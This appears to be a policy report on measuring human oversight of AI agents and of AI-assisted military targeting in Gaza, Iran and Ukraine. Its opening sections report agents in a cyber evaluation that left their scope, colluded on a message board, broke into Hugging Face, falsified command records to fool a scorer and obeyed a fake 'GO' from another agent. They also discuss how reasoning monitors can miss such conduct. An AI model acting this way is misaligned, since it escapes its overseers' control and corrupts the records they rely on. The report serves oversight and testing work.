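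Task difficulty also affects the rate. In a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Such mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also left their scope in some runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI found a similar pattern in the incident described next. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Testers should therefore report the rate separately for solvable and unsolvable tasks.

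### What the records held in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

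The investigators had two main records, a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents wrote and did. To check one against the other, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

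The same check would work for independent recording. The officer's program might log 600 isolated machines while a separate network monitor recorded 640, which would show that the program's log was incomplete. Both records could still miss some isolations, so a reviewer should treat agreement between them as evidence that the log is complete, but not as proof. The check is also much weaker if a single fault or intruder could affect both records.

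Agents had falsified records of the commands they ran, or of the results, in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, and caution that the true share could be higher because more careful falsifications would have been harder to spot. Agents also tried to edit or delete logs within their reach, but OpenAI did not rely on those logs. The investigators saw no agent successfully alter an official transcript after the event, though they could not rule it out.

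According to their written reasoning, agents wanted to falsify records to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. They did not write about deceiving human investigators. The reason makes little difference to anyone who relies on the records. A military system scored on completing missions could have the same incentive to falsify its log, even if no one designed it to deceive.

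The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI stated that it could not reconstruct these within its time and computing limits, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them. The agents' names were also unreliable. One agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. At least 19 agents later began to sign messages cryptographically, but the signatures proved only that two messages came from the same signer. For a military network, a reviewer should ask for every agent to have a separate identity, issued and recorded outside the agents' control.

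Proving who had attacked Hugging Face took evidence from both that company and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The companies could compare evidence because both wanted to know who was responsible. An armed force and its adversary would have much less reason to show each other their records.

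### Detection, stopping and notification

The time to detection in this case depends on which event starts the clock and who has to notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report give these dates:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access that its test did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked the activity to a cyber evaluation and to the board, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
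- On 5 July, after an outage, a second alert led staff to take the affected service offline. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Evaluations resumed two days later.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing whose agents were behind it.
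- On 19 July, a third alert led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found the connection and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

Detection took eight days, measured from the first compromise of Hugging Face to the third alert. Someone at OpenAI knew almost at once when agents first showed signs of leaving their scope, but the company took about eight weeks from that point to act on the complete evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. The date a tool raises an alert is therefore a poor measure of detection. A better measure is the date someone with the authority to stop the system understands what it is doing, and the reviewer should record both dates.

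The early signs were less clear in June than they look in hindsight. The on-call staff had an alert about activity inside a research network, and nobody had yet broken into another company. But the staff had linked the alert to the message board, and the leaders handling the July outage did not know this. A reviewer could check for this weakness in advance by tracing a sample of old alerts and counting how many reached someone who could stop the run.

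The stopping point was also hard to date. OpenAI stopped the active evaluations soon after the third alert. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, then found one more saved version and shut it down on 29 July. The time to stop was therefore less than a day for the active evaluations, four days for the known copies and ten days for the last copy.

The attack had ended earlier. Around 1.30 on the morning of 12 July, many of the agents stopped simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues think this was probably because an outside process had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Neither event showed that OpenAI's oversight worked, so a reviewer should count a stop as evidence of oversight only if a responsible person or a safeguard built for the purpose caused it.

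The incident at AISI was shorter, with out-of-scope activity running from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. That is fast for people, but a program that takes ten actions a second could take 36,000 in that time. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran and is now introducing it.

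The longest delays occurred in Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending for an internal test gained access to non-public data in a Medicare statistics portal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the data included aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual records. The delay is usually quoted as 84 days, from access on 18 June to OpenAI's notification on 10 September.

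Documents released to the Australian parliament in November give a more detailed account. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent gained access early on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. On a single clock, the interval was 83 days. It had three parts:

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Access until OpenAI recorded the incident | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
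| Record until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email until the agency's security staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |

The first delay was in detection, because OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of runs. OpenAI attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a false report wastes the recipient's time, but the agency could have started its own checks weeks earlier if OpenAI had reported sooner. The third delay occurred because OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the way OpenAI notified the agency unacceptable.

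The government caused some of the remaining delay. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The time to notification should therefore end when a responsible person at the affected organisation has read the message, not when it was sent.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. A person or a second model can read this text for signs that the agent is about to leave its scope. Unlike the explanation on the targeting officer's screen, which is produced afterwards, the model writes this text while working on the task. A reviewer still has to check that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

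In the Hugging Face case, the network records showed that agents had entered the company's systems but could not show why. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were looking mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and less for answers to their tasks. It also showed that some agents had recognised the limits of their task. One wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", and a few declined to take part.

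The reasoning text could also reveal a mistake about authority. One agent paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!", although no responsible person had authorised anything. The reasoning shows that the agent accepted permission from a source with no right to give it, whereas an action log alone would show only a pause followed by an intrusion.

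OpenAI had monitors that read written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would freeze the monitor and then try it on incidents its designers had not seen. The reviewer should also ask what share of all runs the monitor covers.

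Using the reasoning took the investigators a lot of work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them, spending about $400,000 in computing credits. The reading agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the reading agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

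An agent's reasoning may also leave unclear what the agent understood. AISI could not establish when its agent recognised that it was acting on the real internet, or how far it treated the exercise as fiction, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

Another reason for caution is that later models may be less candid in their reasoning. The agents that falsified their command records made little effort to falsify their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren’t necessarily logged?" They may have been candid partly because nothing they believed about the scorer gave them a reason to hide their thinking. If a later model's training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the text could become cleaner while the behaviour stays the same.

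OpenAI stated in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less dependable as evidence with GPT-6 Astra, its next major model. The month before, it had required monitoring of such reasoning whenever models of that class use tools. A requirement to run the monitor is therefore a weak indicator unless someone measures how much the monitor catches for each new model.

A decline could be hard to see from the alerts. Suppose that agents leave their scope in 100 of 100,000 runs. A monitor flags 90 of those runs and also, wrongly, 1 per cent of the other 99,900:

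| | Violations flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90 | 10 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Newer model with less dependable reasoning | 60 | 40 | 999 | 1,059 |

The monitor now misses four times as many violations, but the number of alerts has fallen by less than 3 per cent, so staff who watched only the alerts would not notice the decline. To measure it, testers have to plant violations and count how many the monitor flags. They should also run a monitor that sees only the agent's actions, because the difference between the two detection rates shows how much seeing the agent's reasoning helps.

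The table also shows that about 11 in 12 alerts are false even with the better monitor. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff could let activity continue without showing this. The new rule will work only if severe alerts are few enough for people to take each one seriously.

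### What carries over to defence

The rates from these incidents do not apply to fielded systems, because the agents were tested without the safeguards that the companies provide to customers. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its public product in the same evaluation could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. AISI separately reported, from a joint exercise on testing agents, that small changes in method can greatly affect the results. An armed force therefore has to measure its own system in the configuration it will field.

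An offensive military tool might be configured more like the system in the tests than like the public product. A consumer service refuses to attack networks, but a military tool could not do its job if it refused, so its developers would probably remove the same filters that the testers had switched off. They would then depend on other limits to keep the tool within its scope.

The methods are easier to apply to defence systems. A defence tester could give an agent an objective it cannot achieve within its authorised scope and see whether it stops and reports the problem. The tester could also post a false authorisation from another program and count how often the agent accepts it. A third test could run several agents at once, leaving traces of earlier runs in place, because testing agents one at a time would have missed the cooperation that made the Hugging Face attack possible.

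Measuring the time to detection and the time to stop requires a drill. Someone stages an out-of-scope action at three on a Sunday morning, without warning the staff, and records when the alert sounds, when a person with authority understands it and when the last copy stops. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact will not be enough, and called for real-time oversight. For a program that isolates 20 machines a second, real-time oversight has to include an automatic limit, such as a pause after 50 machines until the officer approves more.

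Automatic stops need testing too, because stopping can be harmful. If the overnight program halts during a real attack, the infection spreads. The drill should include an emergency in which the right decision is to let the program continue. Otherwise, the force could record a very short time to stop by using a program that shuts down at the slightest irregularity, and the operators would soon learn to disable the limit.

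To investigate a real incident, outsiders would need access arranged beforehand. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks an inquiry should answer, including which safeguards were active, whether an agent took steps to deceive people and whether its training had reinforced the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. An armed force that bought its agent from a company might hold the action logs but not the training records. It could then establish which safeguards were active, but not whether training had reinforced the behaviour, unless the contract gave it access to those records.

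Notification is the hardest of the five measures to apply, because an armed force will not tell an adversary about an operation against it, and states keep most cyber operations secret. But secrecy towards an adversary does not justify failing to notify the hospital that shares the base's server. Before the program runs, the officer can list the outsiders it might affect, with a contact name and a telephone number answered at night for each. A reviewer can check the list by calling the numbers.

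## Human oversight of AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

Outsiders studying how people supervise targeting software in a real war have to rely on accounts from unnamed officers, leaked inquiries, official statements and wreckage, because they can't run drills themselves. Some evidence of this kind exists for Israel's campaign in Gaza, the American campaign against Iran and the drone war in Ukraine.

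### Indicators that a war could supply

An armed force could calculate five indicators from its own records, without staging anything:

- **Recommendations per reviewer:** proposals that reach reviewers in a shift ÷ reviewers on duty.
- **Time per decision:** the median time between a proposal appearing and someone approving or rejecting it.
- **Share rejected:** the override rate, which doesn't show whether officers rejected the right proposals.
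- **Evidence seen:** the share of proposals for which the reviewer opened the underlying image, intercept or report before deciding.
- **Errors traced and corrected:** confirmed errors whose cause someone found and fixed ÷ all confirmed errors.

The software can log the first four automatically. The fifth depends on someone finding out what each strike hit.

Time per decision is hard to interpret without knowing what other checks exist and how reviewers divide their time. Twenty seconds may be plenty for the last of six checks but far too little if there is only one. A median of 20 seconds could also come from an officer who approves most proposals at a glance and spends ten minutes on the doubtful ones, which is sensible if she correctly identifies the proposals that need closer review.

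### Israel's target-generation tools in Gaza

*How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the Centre for European Policy, names three Israeli programs. Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommended more places to bomb than human analysts could have, including the homes of junior operatives. Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy tracked when they were at home.

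The best-known figure for human review time comes from a single investigation, *'Lavender'*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 after speaking to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. By the officers' account, the Lavender software marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had the link to Hamas that the software had assigned.

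Küsters and Conradie cite a similar figure from Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, who wrote that only around 90 per cent of the targets were legitimate. Her figure probably comes from the same sample, so it adds little independent support. It also describes something slightly different, because a person can have a link to Hamas without being a lawful target.

The 10 per cent is the software's error rate before anyone reviews the names. For oversight, the share of those errors that reviewers caught matters more, but nobody has published it. Suppose a batch of 1,000 names contains 100 wrong ones, 20 of which belong to women. An officer who checks only the person's sex removes those 20 and approves the other 80. Her over-reliance, the share of wrong names she approves, is 80 per cent, and about 8 per cent of all the names she approves are still wrong. Her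 check misses every wrongly listed man whose phone or surname resembles a militant's.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

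The reply and the officer's account could both be accurate, since the reply describes what the directives require and the officer described what he or she did. One officer also can't speak for every unit or every month of the war. The military could check the 20-second figure against its own logs, if they record when each proposal appeared and when someone approved it. Until it publishes such data, the officer's account is credible evidence that some reviews took 20 seconds, but a poor basis for estimating the average.

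Casualty figures don't measure how often the software or its users misidentify people. Küsters and Conradie cite a Guardian report that the Israeli military's data indicated a civilian death rate of 83 per cent. That figure includes both people who were misidentified and people who died because they were near a correctly identified target. A commander who accepts many civilian deaths for each militant can produce a very high rate even if his reviewers never misidentify anyone.

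### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, US Central Command (Centcom) claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average does not measure review time, because staff had prepared the targets beforehand and several people may have worked on each.

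The preparation was also fast. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that staff matched sites from the military's target library in days, compared with weeks or months in earlier conflicts. They had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets.

If reviewers worked ten hours a day for five days, a team of 40 could give each target two hours of one person's attention, while a team of four could give it 12 minutes. The number of reviewers isn't public, so the claimed tempo is compatible with either.

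Much of the speed came from the Maven Smart System, a product of the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, relies on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. They said that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. This comparison, too, covers how quickly lists are produced but not how long anyone then looked at the entries.

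### How a school stayed on the target list

One entry on the list was a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it on the first day. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other reports give up to 175 deaths.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

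The site was entered into Maven with this classification, and Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. According to officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

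If the officials are right, this was a failure of internal transparency, because some users misunderstood what their system did. A short test before the war could have revealed the misunderstanding. A tester would ask each user what Maven would do with a site whose classification was nine years old, then enter such a site and compare the answers with the result. A user who wrongly expects a warning will take its absence as evidence that the data is sound.

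A better screen would have helped only partly. Maven could have displayed the age of the classification, which might have prompted someone to request a new image, but the analyst's note from 2019 was in a separate system and would still have been missing. To check whether corrections reach the targeting database, a reviewer could take 50 that analysts have logged anywhere in the organisation and count how many changed the database within a month.

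The officials also said that nobody from the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm had reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these units, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

If comparing one database entry with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, checking a thousand targets would take 167 hours. Ten people could finish in about 17 hours each, while one person would need more than four working weeks. On these assumptions, the old team could have checked every target in the days before the war, but the new team could not. The officials did not claim that the review would have saved the school, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether the review would have raised questions about the site.

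The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. The commercial images strongly support this conclusion because they showed the changes years before the attack.

### What is known about AI's part

Accounts of Minab often run together several claims with very different support:

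| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI systems to process information in the campaign | Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper | Acknowledged |
| Maven recommended the school site for the first day | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry | Reported, with no published finding |
| Some staff relied on Maven too much | The same officials | Reported, with no published finding |
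| A person made the final decision | Cooper's general account of US practice, and the opinion of a retired general | Likely, but no record of the approval is public |
| The software malfunctioned | No public evidence, and Palantir denies it | Unsupported |
| The language model Claude identified the school as a target | Secondary commentary | Alleged |

The last claim goes furthest beyond its evidence. Anthropic's model Claude was integrated into Maven, and Küsters and Conradie write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school. They cite a newsletter and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that blaming AI misses a more worrying truth. Bloomberg later described an old classification that passed through Maven, which could have happened without a language model picking out the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab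 school strike* also concludes that the available reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack the school.

Claude may still have been involved, for example by summarising or ranking the targets. Investigators could determine this from the logs, provided the logs record which component produced each recommendation and what the officers saw. An entry that read only "Maven recommended" would not settle this, because Maven contains many components.

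EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) makes clear that the retired general David Petraeus was giving his own assessment in October. Even if he is right that a person made the final call, his statement settles little about oversight because it doesn't include how long that person took, what evidence they saw, or whether anyone had the authority and time to send the target back.

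Later reporting has not filled these gaps. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, and by September the officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 22 November, 72news.ru still reported that the causes of the strike had not been named, in a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

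A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir had since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The function has already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but also means that Minab was not the only faulty entry. A reviewer would want to know how many entries it checked, how many faults it found, and how many known faults it missed in a test. Without these figures, staff might again expect more from the software than it can do.

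### Drones without a link in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, a person had the formal power to approve or reject each target. But AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

In June 2026, reports emerged that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, had claimed that ten "Terminator" drones lost their communications link and used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself.

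Both accounts come from people with an interest in the matter, since a developer gains from the reputation of his drones and the Ukrainian commanders were describing an enemy weapon. The missing antenna is better evidence because other people can examine the wreck. It supports the claim that nobody steered the drone at the end, but not that the drone chose whom to attack, because cameras and a chip could also guide a drone to a fixed point that a person selected before launch. Investigators would need the software and the mission file to determine which happened, and either may have been lost in the crash.

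The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. People chose these categories, which places some limit on what the drone can target. Infantry are the hardest to judge, because a surrendering or wounded soldier may look much like a fighting one on camera.

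It is unclear how common such attacks are. Küsters and Conradie cite a Ukrainian figure of more than 22,000 robotic missions within three months. The figure covers robotic missions in general and doesn't separate those with a link from those without one, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of unsupervised attacks, let alone mistaken ones.

### What the public evidence fills in

| Indicator | Gaza | Iran | Ukraine, drones without a link |
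|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per reviewer | Dozens a day, from one officer | Unknown, because the number of reviewers is secret | Does not apply after launch |
| Time per decision | About 20 seconds, from one officer | Unknown; only the time to compile lists is reported | No decision by a person during the attack; planning time unknown |
| Share rejected | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, including how often drones abort |
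| Evidence seen | Disputed between the officer and the military | Unknown for the person who approved Minab | Nobody sees the drone's view once the link has gone |
| Errors traced and corrected | One sample check before wide use; later corrections unknown | Minab traced internally and a software check added; overall rate unknown | No published rate |

The table's entries for Gaza come largely from one investigation, and those for Iran from anonymous officials. The share of AI recommendations that reviewers rejected is blank in every column. That share, combined with a sample of errors confirmed later, would show whether reviewers had rejected any recommendations that they should have.

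The first four rows suit decision support much better than autonomous weapons. For a drone that has lost its link, a reviewer needs to examine what people decided before launch.

### Whether fast approval is nominal

Küsters and Conradie argue that American and Israeli oversight satisfies the human-in-the-loop requirement only in name. Officers have a veto, but speed, opaque software, automation bias and pressure from above make them unlikely to use it well. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI reduces the time available to intervene.

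Speed alone doesn't prove that an approval is nominal. An approval is nominal if the officer would approve a wrong proposal about as readily as a right one, which depends on both how much time she has and what she can check in that time. Testers could give officers the same mix of sound and faulty proposals with 20 seconds, two minutes or 20 minutes for each, then repeat the trial with access to fresh satellite images. Without a fresh image, extra time might not help an officer catch an error like the one at Minab, because the screen would show the same wrong classification throughout.

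The critics' case is strongest where speed removes people from the process. Targets traditionally passed through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, each of whom might notice something different. If all of them now work from the same Maven entry, their four approvals could amount to only one independent check of the data. A reviewer could count how many people in the chain consulted a source that did not come through the software.

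Defenders of AI targeting argue that greater precision reduces civilian casualties. Küsters and Conradie say there is no evidence of this and that the available evidence suggests the opposite. They are right that nobody has demonstrated the benefit. But high casualties in Gaza do not show that the software made each strike less accurate, because the number of strikes and the accepted level of civilian deaths also affect the total. A fair comparison would need error rates per strike for similar targets with and without the software, and no armed force has published them.

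### Control exercised before launch

Wood, who prioritizes predictability over explanations, argues that commanders can keep control of a weapon by setting limits before launch, even if nobody supervises the attack. A commander who knows how the weapon behaves can decide where, when and against what to use it.

Limits on where and how long a drone searches can greatly reduce the risk of mistakes. Suppose a drone searches an area for military lorries and mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a target. If 30 civilian lorries pass through the area during its flight, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If only two pass through, it is about 2 per cent. By choosing a quieter road or a shorter flight, the commander can reduce the risk as much as a far better classifier would, without needing a link to the drone.

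If an evacuation convoy of 30 lorries turns onto the quiet road after launch, the risk in the same calculation rises back to 26 per cent, and nobody can call the drone off. Limits set in advance are therefore safest when the flight is short and the area is unlikely to change, as with a ship far from civilian traffic, and much less safe for a drone that circles a town for an hour. The calculation also assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, although it may misidentify every lorry in a convoy of identical lorries or none of them.

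Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, and it can also defeat a limit on where the drone may attack, because that limit depends on the drone locating itself accurately. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, in which the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming had disrupted them. If so, the drones attacked the intended type of target but in the wrong country.

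A reviewer who accepts Wood's approach can still ask for measurements:

- the share of test flights under jamming in which the drone stays inside its area, or aborts when it can't establish its position
- the share of civilian objects that it attacks in tests, counted separately for each type of target it may choose
- the age, at the moment of launch, of the commander's information about civilians in the area
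- the longest time between the last human decision and the attack

Minab is a hard case for both sides of this argument. The missiles were not choosing their own targets, so a person's decision before launch determined where they would go. Wood could say that this was an intelligence failure and that watching the missiles in flight would not have fixed it. His critics could say that a decision before launch is of little value when it relies on nine-year-old information. Both points hold, and both call for testing the quality of what people know when they commit to an attack.

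### Britain's debate about choosing targets

Britain has begun to debate how far human involvement in targeting can be reduced. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it did not have, and did not intend to develop, fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons without such involvement or outside human responsibility.

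In 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He argued that adversaries won't care about keeping one, and insisted that his position was consistent with existing policy. The government had already launched a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are having the same debate.

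Carns may be right about the wording. "Context-appropriate" human involvement doesn't have to take place during the attack, so a person who sets the area and target types before launch could satisfy the requirement. Dorsey told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. She added that removing them could put significant pressure on the law on responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

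The vaguest part of Carns's position is "when required", because it leaves open who or what decides when that is. If a drone starts choosing its own targets whenever it loses its link, an enemy can take the human out of the loop by jamming that link. Under a stricter rule, a commander would have to authorise that mode before each launch, and the drone would be limited to a smaller area and fewer target types than when someone is watching. The ministry could also publish the kinds of mission for which it would never allow the mode.

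Britain has since changed its government, and *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the new one has strengthened its ambitions for military AI. Many of these involve software that keeps a person in the loop. In January the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision-support tools, mainly for Asgard, a programme meant to help the army find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that critics warn the speed will lead to more civilian casualties.

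Public debate about removing humans from targeting decisions could draw attention away from these tools. People were in charge of approvals throughout the American process that led to the Minab strike, so a rule requiring people to choose targets would have changed nothing. For Asgard, a reviewer would learn more from the number of proposals per officer, the age of the data used for each proposal and the results of trials with planted errors.

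An overseer would also need to know what the strikes hit. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the British Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry can't calculate what share of errors it has traced and corrected, whether an officer or a drone chose the targets.

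## What states and suppliers disclose to outsiders

External transparency is what other states, legislatures and the public can find out, and anyone assessing it has to work without access to operators' screens, system logs or code. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a ministry keeps records of civilian harm. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

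### Six indicators that need no security clearance

No international body seems to have adopted a common list for states, but an outsider can look for these six kinds of disclosure:

| Indicator | How an outsider can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Find the text and see who must approve what | Practice that differs from the policy |
| Published review procedure | Find out who reviews a system, when, and who can refuse it | The results of the reviews |
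| Statement of systems in use | Compare it with contracts, trade fairs and wreckage | Software that arrived in an update |
| Incident reports | Compare them with incidents that others have documented | Incidents that no outsider noticed |
| Reports to the legislature | Look up their dates and subjects in the public record | Classified reports |
| Access for independent evaluators | Ask the evaluators what they saw and what they could publish | Whatever the ministry kept from them |

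A complete list of systems in use can still leave out most of the AI. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that armed forces may acquire AI inside a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that several systems share. If the officer's targeting software came as an update to a mapping program, it would not appear on a list of weapons.

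Incident reports are easier to count, but reporting rates can mislead when outsiders have limited access to the area. If outsiders document 12 mistaken strikes and the ministry publishes reports on three, its reporting rate is 25 per cent. A force that fights where journalists can't go might have only two documented strikes and publish reports on both, for a rate of 100 per cent. The assessor should therefore give the number of documented strikes and the number of published reports, and say how easily outsiders could reach the area.

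### Four states compared

In the table below, "unclear" means that the sources in the last row do not settle the question, so a state marked this way may disclose more than the table shows.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes, Directive 3000.09 | Yes, the 2022 policy | Partly, a 2020 method without official status | Partly, a summary of the military's directives |
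| Review procedure | Yes, in outline | Partly, general guidance from 2024 | Partly, the method's checklist and plan | Unclear |
| Systems in use | Partly, use of AI acknowledged | Partly, suppliers named | Partly, a case study of one tool | Partly, a short description after press reports |
| Incident reports | Not for Minab, where the inquiry is unpublished | Unclear, and the ministry does not record civilian harm | Unclear | Unclear |
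| Reports to the legislature | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Independent evaluators | Unclear | Guidance calls for third-party audits, but results are unclear | Partly, for one tool | Partly, a study with a replica |
| Main sources | Stumborg and colleagues; The Straits Times; Centcom's commander | Financial Times; *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*; Computer Weekly; Overton | Devitt and colleagues; *A method for ethical AI in Defence* | Marijan; +972 Magazine; Schneier on Security |

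All four states publish something about their rules, but there is less evidence about what happened in practice. For example, anyone can read Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon has withheld its inquiry into the Minab school strike, from which outsiders would learn far more about how its oversight works.

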